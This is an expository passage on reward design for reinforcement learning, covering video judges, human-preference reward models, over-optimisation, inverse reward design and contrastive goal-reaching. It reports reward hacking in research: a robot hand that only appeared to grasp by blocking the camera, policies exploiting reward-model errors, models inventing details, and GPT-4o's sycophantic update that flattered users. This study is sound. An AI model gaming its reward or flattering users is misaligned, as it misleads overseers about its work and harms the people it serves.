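*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that chooses rewards by judging the policy's behaviour. It never uses the benchmark score, which may be a poor guide, to make this choice. RDA uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, it uses videos of the policy to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, then revises both the subtasks and the code.

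In one HumanoidBench task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. The policy trained with a Eureka reward threw the package. Under an early RDA policy, the humanoid moved the package to the goal by leaning on it with its torso, which wasn't what the instruction meant. The judge scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and described the contact as weak. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand touches it less, so pushing with one hand or the torso earns nothing from that term.

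The package reached the goal every time from an early round onward, so a system that optimized only for success could have stopped there. Over the following rounds, its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this measure and Eureka averaged 0.47, but RDA's success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. In the published version, Lee and colleagues say that their main contribution is alignment with the instruction, not raw success. However, GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, and no people rated the videos. RDA's own judge was GPT-5, which is also a vision-language model, so the two may miss the same errors.

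On two test tasks, however, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83. RDA also requires a lot of training. On HumanoidBench, Lee and colleagues trained 40 policies for 10 million steps each, eight times the total in BIRD's example budget.

A video judge can score only what the video shows, and in BIRD's tests RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, where success depends on things like contact force and speed. People had the same difficulty on Assistax, where they often could not see whether the tool was touching its target. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark score there, compared with 0.78 on Meta-World.

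BIRD's judge received 20 frames of each run, or one every 50 steps in a run of 1,000 steps, so it could miss a brief blow even if force were visible. The judge was also least accurate on high-scoring policies. Its ratings of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. This could limit how far RDA can improve a policy, because RDA relies on the judge to tell good policies from very good ones.

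Averaging can also hide a serious fault. The package task had seven subtasks, so a policy that fails one completely loses only a seventh of the score. If that subtask were "do not hurt the patient", a policy that hurts the patient could still outscore a gentle one that does worse on the other subtasks.

Some failures had simpler causes. The BIRD team found that some camera angles hid the outcome the judge was supposed to score, and that some task descriptions were wrong. People discovered the camera problem by looking at clips the judge had already scored.

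### Search against intuition

The BIRD team argues for relying more on search and less on human ideas about reward design. It cites Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing tend to beat methods built on human insight in the long run. Rewards written by language models with a search loop can outperform hand-written ones. Most of the refinements that researchers expected to help, including many of the team's own, showed no clear benefit.

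The team also tried to improve the search method itself. Starting from RDA, it tested 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one that scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. This variant still used only a video judge, but the judge now also received numbers from the simulator. A second version used the reference reward instead of the judge. Across all 21 tasks, the reference-reward version ranked first among eight methods and the video-judge version ranked second. The rankings stayed the same when the team left out every task used in development, so the gain was not just luck on the four original tasks.

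This is good evidence that search finds higher scores, but neither new method consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that better search will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the search also optimises for naturalness. They have not tested this, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that whether the gap widens would depend on the metric, since four of their nine wrong rewards did no harm as agents improved.

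For now, a designer who uses such a system can expect to write less code but still has to decide what counts as success and inspect the result. Some of the checks used in that inspection can be added to the search. Assistax includes a separate reward based on human preferences, and the policy that crushed the patient's arm scored poorly on it. A search that also used this reward could have rejected that policy, but this works only for harms that somebody has already thought to measure.

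## A backflip learned from human comparisons

People can often recognise what they want even when they can't write it down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a written reward. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

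The researchers also wrote a reward for the same move by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took two hours and the resulting backflip was "a lot less elegant". The reward was

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is height, $p$ measures how strongly the motors drive the joints and $b$ is the speed of backward travel. This is a comparison on a single task, and the researchers picked between the clips themselves, so a stranger to the project might have needed longer.

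### From choices to a reward

Watching all 70 hours of practice was impractical, so the researchers trained a reward model, a network that learned to predict the person's choices between clips and supplied the reward. While the robot practised, the system kept sending the person new pairs of clips and updating the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The model gives each step a reward and adds the rewards up over a clip. If the totals for two clips are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

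$$P = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will pick the first clip. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, so the error is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error over all comparisons.

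People sometimes click on the wrong clip. If the clips' predicted total rewards differed by 10, one wrong click would produce an error of 10 and distort the rewards. Christiano and his co-authors therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits that error to about 3.

Comparisons can't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 3 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, although the same addition made the grid-world agent avoid its goal. The researchers shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

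*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which the agent never saw. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. On the simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary training. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, which amounted to a shaping reward, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

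### A hand that only appeared to grasp

In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The reward model had correctly predicted what people would approve of, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the behavior.

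In Pong, by contrast, the problem came from the reward model. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the model was trained on clips of an unskilled agent and learned only part of the game. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. People therefore have to keep comparing clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

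Developers now train language models in a similar way, using written answers instead of clips. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can fail as the robot hand did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

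The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The trial and the added reward both measured roughly whether users liked the answers, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that users liked them for the wrong reasons.

### How far to trust a reward model

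A reward model can also mispredict people's judgements, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit those errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

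They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With $d$ as its square root, the average gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

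where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method.

Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two methods.

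One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

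The proxy gave the highest score to the right answer among 10 answers, but to "tornado" among 100. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored "pothole" above "sponge." The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

Gao and colleagues discuss two likely causes. Part of any proxy score is noise, so choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for errors that raise the score. If noise and true quality vary equally, an answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy is on average only 1 above average in quality. This slows the rise in the gold score but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

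Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, larger networks did over-optimise more.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. It predicts the average score, but not what the highest-scoring answers will look like.

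### Later work on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under very general conditions, the true reward has at most one peak as optimisation increases. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduces over-optimisation, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

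Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies raising $K$ by only about 0.7. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons.

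The rule fitted the results well in experiments over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well in several settings, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They have not tested the rule with human judges or on a policy in training.

### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

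Developers usually check a reward model by how often it correctly predicts comparisons it hasn't seen. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how little this can reveal about the policy. The researchers built one reward model on Qwen and another on Llama, two families of open language models, using comparisons from the same pool. Both correctly predicted 79.8% of unseen comparisons. The researchers then trained two language models against each reward model and asked them ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

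| Training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left ordinary questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
| With the Qwen reward model | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| With the Llama reward model | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

One reward model produced models that confidently invented details, and the other produced models that mostly explained how to look up the answer. Some of this was visible beforehand, because the Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty.

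The two reward models also differed in how much data they needed to reach the same accuracy, which may have contributed. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) controlled for the source and amount of data, and still found that reward models inherit biases from the language model they are built on. A designer who supplies only comparisons therefore also gets that model's existing preferences without having chosen them.

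In the same experiments, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did not use this penalty in most of their runs.

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs, but judges that answered immediately trained better story-writers in seven of eight matched settings. However, the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the evaluator that ranked the writers was also a model that answered immediately. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

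### Lava on a map that had none

A reward model gives a score to any answer, however unfamiliar, without indicating that the score is a guess. Written rewards have the same fault, and inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was meant to correct it. The robot asks which true goals would have led a competent designer to write this reward for the situations they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward and $w$ a possible true one, the method assumes that

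$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)}$$

$V_w(\tilde w)$ is how well the behaviour trained with $\tilde w$ scores under $w$ in the designer's test situation. A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer.

Suppose the designer's map shows two routes to a target worth 10, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. The designer assigns a reward of −1 to each dirt cell and −2 to each grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores 4, rather than the grass route, which scores 2.

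If the designer dislikes grass that much, a reward that leads over dirt is worth 4 to them and one that leads over grass is worth 2. If they mind grass no more than dirt, the dirt reward is still worth 4, but the grass reward is worth 6. Suppose the designer chose between one reward of each kind, with $\beta = 1$. The probability that they would write the dirt reward is $e^4/(e^4+e^2)$, or 88%, in the first case and $e^4/(e^4+e^6)$, or 12%, in the second. Writing the dirt reward is therefore good evidence that they dislike grass.

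The map has no lava, so these percentages are the same whatever the designer thinks of lava, and the robot's beliefs about it don't change.

The robot then has to choose between a direct route across two cells of dirt and two of lava, and a detour across eight cells of dirt. The written reward has no term for lava. Taken literally, it gives the direct route 10 − 2 = 8 and the detour 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot drives into the lava. A cautious robot judges each route by the worst reward it considers possible. If a lava cell could be worth anything from −100 to +50, the direct route could score as low as 10 − 2 − 200 = −192, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

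Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where 5% of the cells were lava. Their robots avoided lava much more reliably than robots that optimized the reward as written, even with only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and no lava detector. The method performed worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The robot's caution can also make it miss rewards. It would have made the same detour if the unfamiliar cells had held gold worth 50 each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases.

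The method assumes that the robot knows which situations the designer had in mind, that its list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one, and that designers make simple, unsystematic errors. The last assumption looks doubtful because many participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake, rating single states.

The method is hard to scale because it requires so much computation. Calculating the percentages above means working out what the robot would do under each reward the designer might have written. The example had two such rewards, but a real designer could write any number, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. The researchers approximated this with a sample of rewards, which is feasible in a small grid. If finding out what a reward leads to takes hours of training, even a modest sample requires a lot of computation. The tested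 version also handles only rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

### A reward that nobody can read

Judging behaviour saves the most work when success is easy to recognise but hard to describe, as with a backflip. In 2017, 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of human time, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. A non-expert could judge those tasks in seconds. Comparing two long answers to a medical question takes more time and expertise, and by Aouad and colleagues' rule, each further comparison brings a smaller gain.

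In exchange for this saving, people give up a reward they can read. Anyone who reads the hand-written backflip formula can see that it favours fast rotation and has no term for landing. The learned reward averages the outputs of several neural networks, so the only practical way to find out what it favours is to test it.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, their scores depended on how a question was framed, and some showed biases about identity groups. This kind of test can't cover longer answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion two-token answers.

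A training run can take hundreds of GPU-hours, so developers would like to know beforehand what a change to the reward model will do. Some forecasts are possible because querying a reward model takes little compute. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample answers from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. They again apply the Price equation, predicting that a feature will become more common if it tends to occur in answers whose score went up. Suppose two of four answers have ten headings each and two have none. If the new model scores the plain answers 0.2 higher and the others 0.2 lower, the covariance between the number of headings and the change in score is −1, and headings should become rarer.

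The researchers finalized their forecasts before 54 training runs. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast agreed across starting policies, and their forecasts explained 82% of the variation in the changes after 200 steps. These figures exclude two of the eight edits because many answers grew to the maximum length, which was grounds for exclusion under a rule set in advance.

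It was harder to forecast which edits would leave the largest gap between proxy and gold scores. The same method ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order of the experimental edits had reversed. The order of three real upgrades to the reward model had not.

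## An agent given one goal state and no reward

Another family of methods uses neither human comparisons nor a reward. The designer supplies only a goal state, which describes how the world should be when the task is done, such as a green block lying in the left-hand bin. The agent has to work out how to reach it.

Researchers call this goal-conditioned learning. The policy takes the goal $g$ as an input along with the present state, and its objective is the discounted chance of being in the goal state:

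$$\rho(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = g)$$

$\rho(g)$ is the chance of finding the agent at the goal if we stop a run at a random moment, with early moments more likely than late ones. The best policy therefore reaches the goal quickly and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that arrives after three steps and stays scores 0.73, one that arrives after five steps and stays scores 0.59, and one that arrives after three steps but leaves one step later scores 0.07.

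A reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else would rank policies the same way, so mathematically there is still a reward. It is about as sparse as a reward can be, and where positions vary continuously, the agent would never collect it because it never hits the goal exactly. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that goal-conditioned learning often still needs a hand-written distance or reward to judge progress. Contrastive reinforcement learning is the best-known attempt to do without either.

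### Picking the real future out of a line-up

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned goal-reaching into a guessing game about the agent's own past. It works like this:

1. The agent tries to reach a goal and stores the run, whether or not it succeeded.
2. The algorithm picks a step from a stored run, then a later state from the same run. The gap between them is random, and short gaps are more likely. This later state is the positive example.
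3. Later states from other runs serve as negative examples.
4. One network, the first encoder, turns the state and action at the chosen step into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A second encoder turns each candidate future into a vector of the same length.
5. Training adjusts both encoders so that the first vector is more similar to the positive example than to the negative ones.
6. The policy learns to pick the action whose vector is most similar to the goal's vector.

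The loss in the fifth step has the name InfoNCE. If $f^{+}$ is the similarity to the positive example and $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the similarities to all the candidates, including the positive one, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{f^{+}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose there are three candidates and similarity is minus the distance between two vectors. The real future is at distance 1 and the other two are at distances 2 and 3. The fraction is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.14 + 0.05), or about 0.67, so the real future is assigned a probability of 67% and the loss is 0.41. If training pushes the two wrong candidates out to distances 4 and 5, the probability rises to 94% and the loss falls to 0.07. If the three candidates look identical, each is assigned a probability of 1/3 and the loss stays at $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

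Eysenbach and colleagues proved that when the encoders are perfectly trained, the similarity between an action and a future state is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the chance that the state appears after the action divided by how common the state is overall. If the goal makes up 2% of all future states but 6% of those that follow a left turn, turning left has a similarity of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If it makes up only 1% of those that follow a right turn, turning right has a similarity of −0.69. The 2% is the same for both actions, so the action with the higher similarity is also the one more likely to lead to the goal.

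Every run provides examples for this game, including runs that fail. An agent that knocks the block onto the floor, for example, still learns how to get a block there.

### Thousands of attempts before the first success

In the original method, the agent practised on many goals. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave the agent only the hard goal in three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. They wrote that the method "seems like it should be terrible at exploration", and they had good reason to expect it to fail. Until the agent first succeeds, the goal never occurs as a positive example, so its similarity to anything is a guess.

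The agent solved all four tasks. On average, it first succeeded after 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, 15,895 at inserting a peg and 11,724 at the maze. A random agent never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot task. Before its first success, the trained agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object and then to pick it up. It did worse when people added a range of easier practice goals.

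A standard algorithm trained on hand-written dense rewards rarely reached any of the goals, even though its reward rose during training. This shows that a designer who supplied one goal state could get better results than one who carefully wrote a reward formula. The rewards were not necessarily bad, because Booth and colleagues found that a reward can suit one algorithm and not another.

The goal state did not determine how the agent would do the job. Three training runs on the bin task differed only in their random seed. One produced an arm that pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin. Another produced an arm that gripped the block, lifted it and dropped it gently. The third produced an arm that switched between the two methods depending on where the block started.

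Deeper networks also change the agent's behaviour. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the networks from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in some tests to 1,024. Agents then spent 2 to 50 times as long near their goals, depending on the task. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer agent collapsed and a 256-layer agent vaulted the wall.

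Pan and colleagues saw similar jumps as networks grew, and some of those jumps made the true reward collapse. The agents here instead got better at what the designer had asked for. Still, someone who knew the goal could have predicted that a better agent would spend more time there, but probably not that it would get there by vaulting a wall.

The newest results extend the method to much longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) use the learned vectors to place waypoints between the present state and the goal, with more waypoints for harder goals. With no reward or demonstration, their agent learned to build towers of up to eight simulated cubes, and of five when it had to use a gripper. Strong exploration methods failed to build the eight-cube tower even once in a billion steps. Park and colleagues note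 that their method also needs a great deal of practice, which would be costly on real robots, and that they have tested it only in simulation.

### Eighteen tasks against hand-written rewards

Most of these studies compared contrastive agents with agents trained on sparse rewards, which are easy to beat. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline, the standard algorithm PPO trained with rewards that designers had written by hand for each environment.

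Their own method, CPPO, is PPO without the reward. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the policy's average action in that state. CPPO makes the same comparison using similarity to the goal. If turning left has a similarity of −1, turning right has −3 and the policy picks each half the time, the average is −2, so left scores +1 and right −1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the reward counts | What the goal specifies |
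|---|---|---|---|
| Navix (grid mazes) | 4 | +1 at the goal cell, −0.01 for each step and each wall collision | The goal cell's coordinates, or full marks on a progress score in the maze with a locked door |
| SMAX (team battles) | 6 | Half for damage, half for winning | Total enemy health of zero |
| Connector (joining pairs of points on a grid) | 4 | +1 for connecting, −0.03 for each step before that | Each agent at distance zero from its target |
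| JaxNav (robots among obstacles) | 1 | Arrival and progress, with penalties for collisions, near-collisions and time | Distance zero from the target |
| JaxGCRL (a robot arm and a four-legged robot) | 3 | Closeness for the arm; for the walker, speed towards the goal and a healthy pose, minus effort | Position of the arm's tip or the walker's torso |

Osman and colleagues trained each method ten times per task, for 80 million steps each, and measured how often the agents succeeded. CPPO matched or beat PPO with rewards on 12 of the 18 tasks and clearly beat earlier contrastive methods on 14.

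In continuous control, where an action is a set of forces or speeds instead of a choice from a short list, PPO with rewards did better overall than CPPO on JaxNav and JaxGCRL. Osman and colleagues suspect the cause is the average in CPPO's comparison. With seven possible actions, the algorithm can calculate the average exactly, but with infinitely many it has to estimate it from a sample, which adds noise. They acknowledge having no strong evidence for this. Continuous control also can't explain every loss, because CPPO fell short on six tasks and only four tasks were continuous.

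Compared with PPO trained on rewards, CPPO did best on tasks where many agents had to succeed together. In Connector, agents draw paths that must not overlap, and a run counts as a win only if all of them connect. With three agents on a small grid, both methods won about 91% of runs. With ten agents, CPPO won 46.2% and PPO 39.3%. With 23 agents, CPPO won 10.7% and PPO 0.6%. One likely reason is that successes become so rare that a network trained to predict the reward gets almost only low values to learn from. The contrastive encoders only have to distinguish one future from another, which they can also learn from failed runs.

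The "dense reward" in the Navix benchmark is only slightly denser than a sparse one. Its penalties are a hundredth the size of the reward for arriving, and PPO's final performance was just as good without them. Matching PPO on the four Navix tasks is therefore little evidence that a goal can replace a carefully shaped reward. The other 14 tasks are a better test.

### Seven rewards against seven goals

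A goal also has to be designed, so Osman and colleagues asked whether the choice of goal or the choice of reward matters more. They trained PPO with seven rewards and CPPO with seven goals on two tasks, Connector with ten agents and a ten-a-side SMAX battle.

| Task | Rewards | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Usual dense reward | Each agent's distance is zero |
| Connector | Minus the distance to the target | The team's average distance is zero |
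| Connector | +1 once when an agent connects | All agents are connected, measured as a fraction |
| Connector | +1 only while all ten are connected | Each agent is at its target's coordinates |
| SMAX | Damage plus winning | Total enemy health is zero |
| SMAX | Kills plus winning | Each enemy's health is zero |
| SMAX | Winning or losing only | No visible enemy is alive, measured as a fraction |

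On both tasks, results varied far more between the best and worst rewards than between the best and worst goals. The researchers conclude that imprecision does far less harm in specifying a goal than in designing a reward, and they stress that some of their goals were deliberately coarse.

However, the sparsest rewards were coarser than the coarsest goals. Suppose each of the ten Connector agents connects half the time, independently of the others. All ten then connect in about one run in 1,024, and the strictest reward is zero in all the rest. The coarsest goal is the fraction of agents connected, so it distinguishes a run with six connected agents (0.6) from a run with three (0.3). SMAX has the same imbalance. Its sparsest reward arrives only at the end of the battle, while its coarsest goal changes whenever a visible enemy dies.

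A goal as coarse as the strictest reward would record only whether all ten agents are connected. Before the first success, every candidate future state would be "no", so the candidates would be identical. The loss would stay at the level of pure guessing, as it did with three identical candidates, and the agent would learn nothing about the goal. If the researchers had included this goal, the spread among goals might have been as wide as the spread among rewards.

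Several of the goals also contain the kind of knowledge that designers put into shaping rewards. When the goal is "distance to the target is zero", the encoders receive the distance as an input, so someone has already decided that distance is what matters. In the Navix maze with a locked door, the goal is a score of 1 on what is effectively a potential function, combining the key's distance from the door and the agent's distance from the exit.

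Goals can have loopholes too. If the goal is that no living enemy is in view, a team could reach it by running away. The researchers prevented this by counting every enemy out of sight as alive and at full health. Reward designers often have to make similar patches.

The conclusion still has some merit. A goal has no weights, so nobody has to decide whether the penalty for an unconnected step should be 0.03 or 0.3. The "all connected" goal and the reward of +1 per connection carry similar information, and so do the two versions of distance. A fair comparison would use only such pairs. It would also tune the learning algorithm separately for each reward, because the PPO settings on both tasks came from earlier work and may have suited the usual rewards best.

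### The reward the designer never wrote

When Liu and colleagues published their method, they could not explain why the agent explored so well before it had ever reached the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues explained this in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). The agent behaves as if its reward were each state's similarity to the goal, as measured by its own encoders.

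Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the vector of a state and action, and $\psi(s)$ for the vector of a state. All vectors have length one, so the similarity of two states, the product of their vectors, runs from −1 to 1. The proof assumes that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average vector of the states that follow. The similarity that the policy maximises is then

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\big]$$

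Apart from the constant in front, the right side is an ordinary return, with $\psi(s)\cdot\psi(g)$ as the reward in state $s$.

This implicit reward changes as the agent learns. At first, the encoders give every state nearly the same vector, so every state resembles the goal. To win the guessing game, the encoders must learn to tell the visited states apart. What those states' vectors have in common doesn't help with this, and since the vectors can't grow longer, training removes the common part, including the resemblance to the goal. The implicit reward therefore falls in places the agent has searched without success but stays high in unexplored places. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent takes that route again.

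Bastankhah and colleagues saw both phases in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a table of vectors instead of neural networks. Before its first success, the agent most often visited the states least similar to the goal, and afterwards it most often visited the most similar ones. When the researchers stored a single number for each pair of states instead of vectors, the agent needed about a hundred times as many samples. The exploration therefore comes from compressing many states into short vectors and does not require a neural network.

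They then tested the theory by changing the encoders' output directly, in a four-room maze. In the first test, they gave a small patch in one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and often made a detour through the patch even when it reached the real goal. In the second, they gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room during and after training, and found other ways to the goal. They also moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal, and the agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

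This makes the agent more predictable in one respect. Anyone who can compute the vectors can map the implicit reward, predict which states will attract the agent, and even steer it. The theory predicted both the agent's mistakes and its successes before the experiments were run. Few of the reward functions in earlier cases allowed anything similar without training an agent first.

But the map comes from training, and it keeps changing while the agent explores. The designer chose a goal state but never wrote or saw the reward that the agent followed, so knowing the goal exactly would not have revealed the detour. The prediction was also rough, because in some runs the agent left the patch and went on to the real goal, even though the patch already gave it the highest implicit reward possible under the formula.

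How the agent behaves when its goal is unreachable depends on the details of its implementation. The version with a table of vectors searched the whole maze and then wandered at random. When Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal and then got stuck.

Steering the agent also requires a specification. To make it avoid a room, the researchers had to say which states belonged to the room, which is easy in a maze where a state is a pair of coordinates. For a robot with a camera, someone would have to identify every image that shows a place it should avoid, and that specification could be as incomplete as a written penalty.

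### What a goal state leaves out

The goal in the JaxGCRL walking tasks is a position for the robot's torso. The hand-written reward for the same tasks also has terms for a healthy pose and for effort. A robot that flings itself to the right position meets the goal, and the shallow humanoid networks of Wang and colleagues learned to do this. A designer who cares how the robot gets there has to specify that separately.

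In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that contrastive agents often reach the goal and then immediately fall over, hit an obstacle or shoot past it into a wall. The objective should discourage this, because an agent whose run has ended can't spend any more time at the goal. They traced the fault to the way the algorithm picks its positive examples.

Consider the random moment from the definition of the objective again. If a run has $L$ steps left before it ends in failure, the chance that this moment comes before the failure is

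$$Z = 1 - \gamma^{L}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $Z$ is about 10% for a run with 10 steps left and 95% for one with 300. The usual algorithm picks positive examples only from before the failure and treats both runs as if $Z$ were 100%. This inflates the short run's value about tenfold and the long run's by 5%. Early in training most runs are short, so the agent learns mainly from runs that were about to fail.

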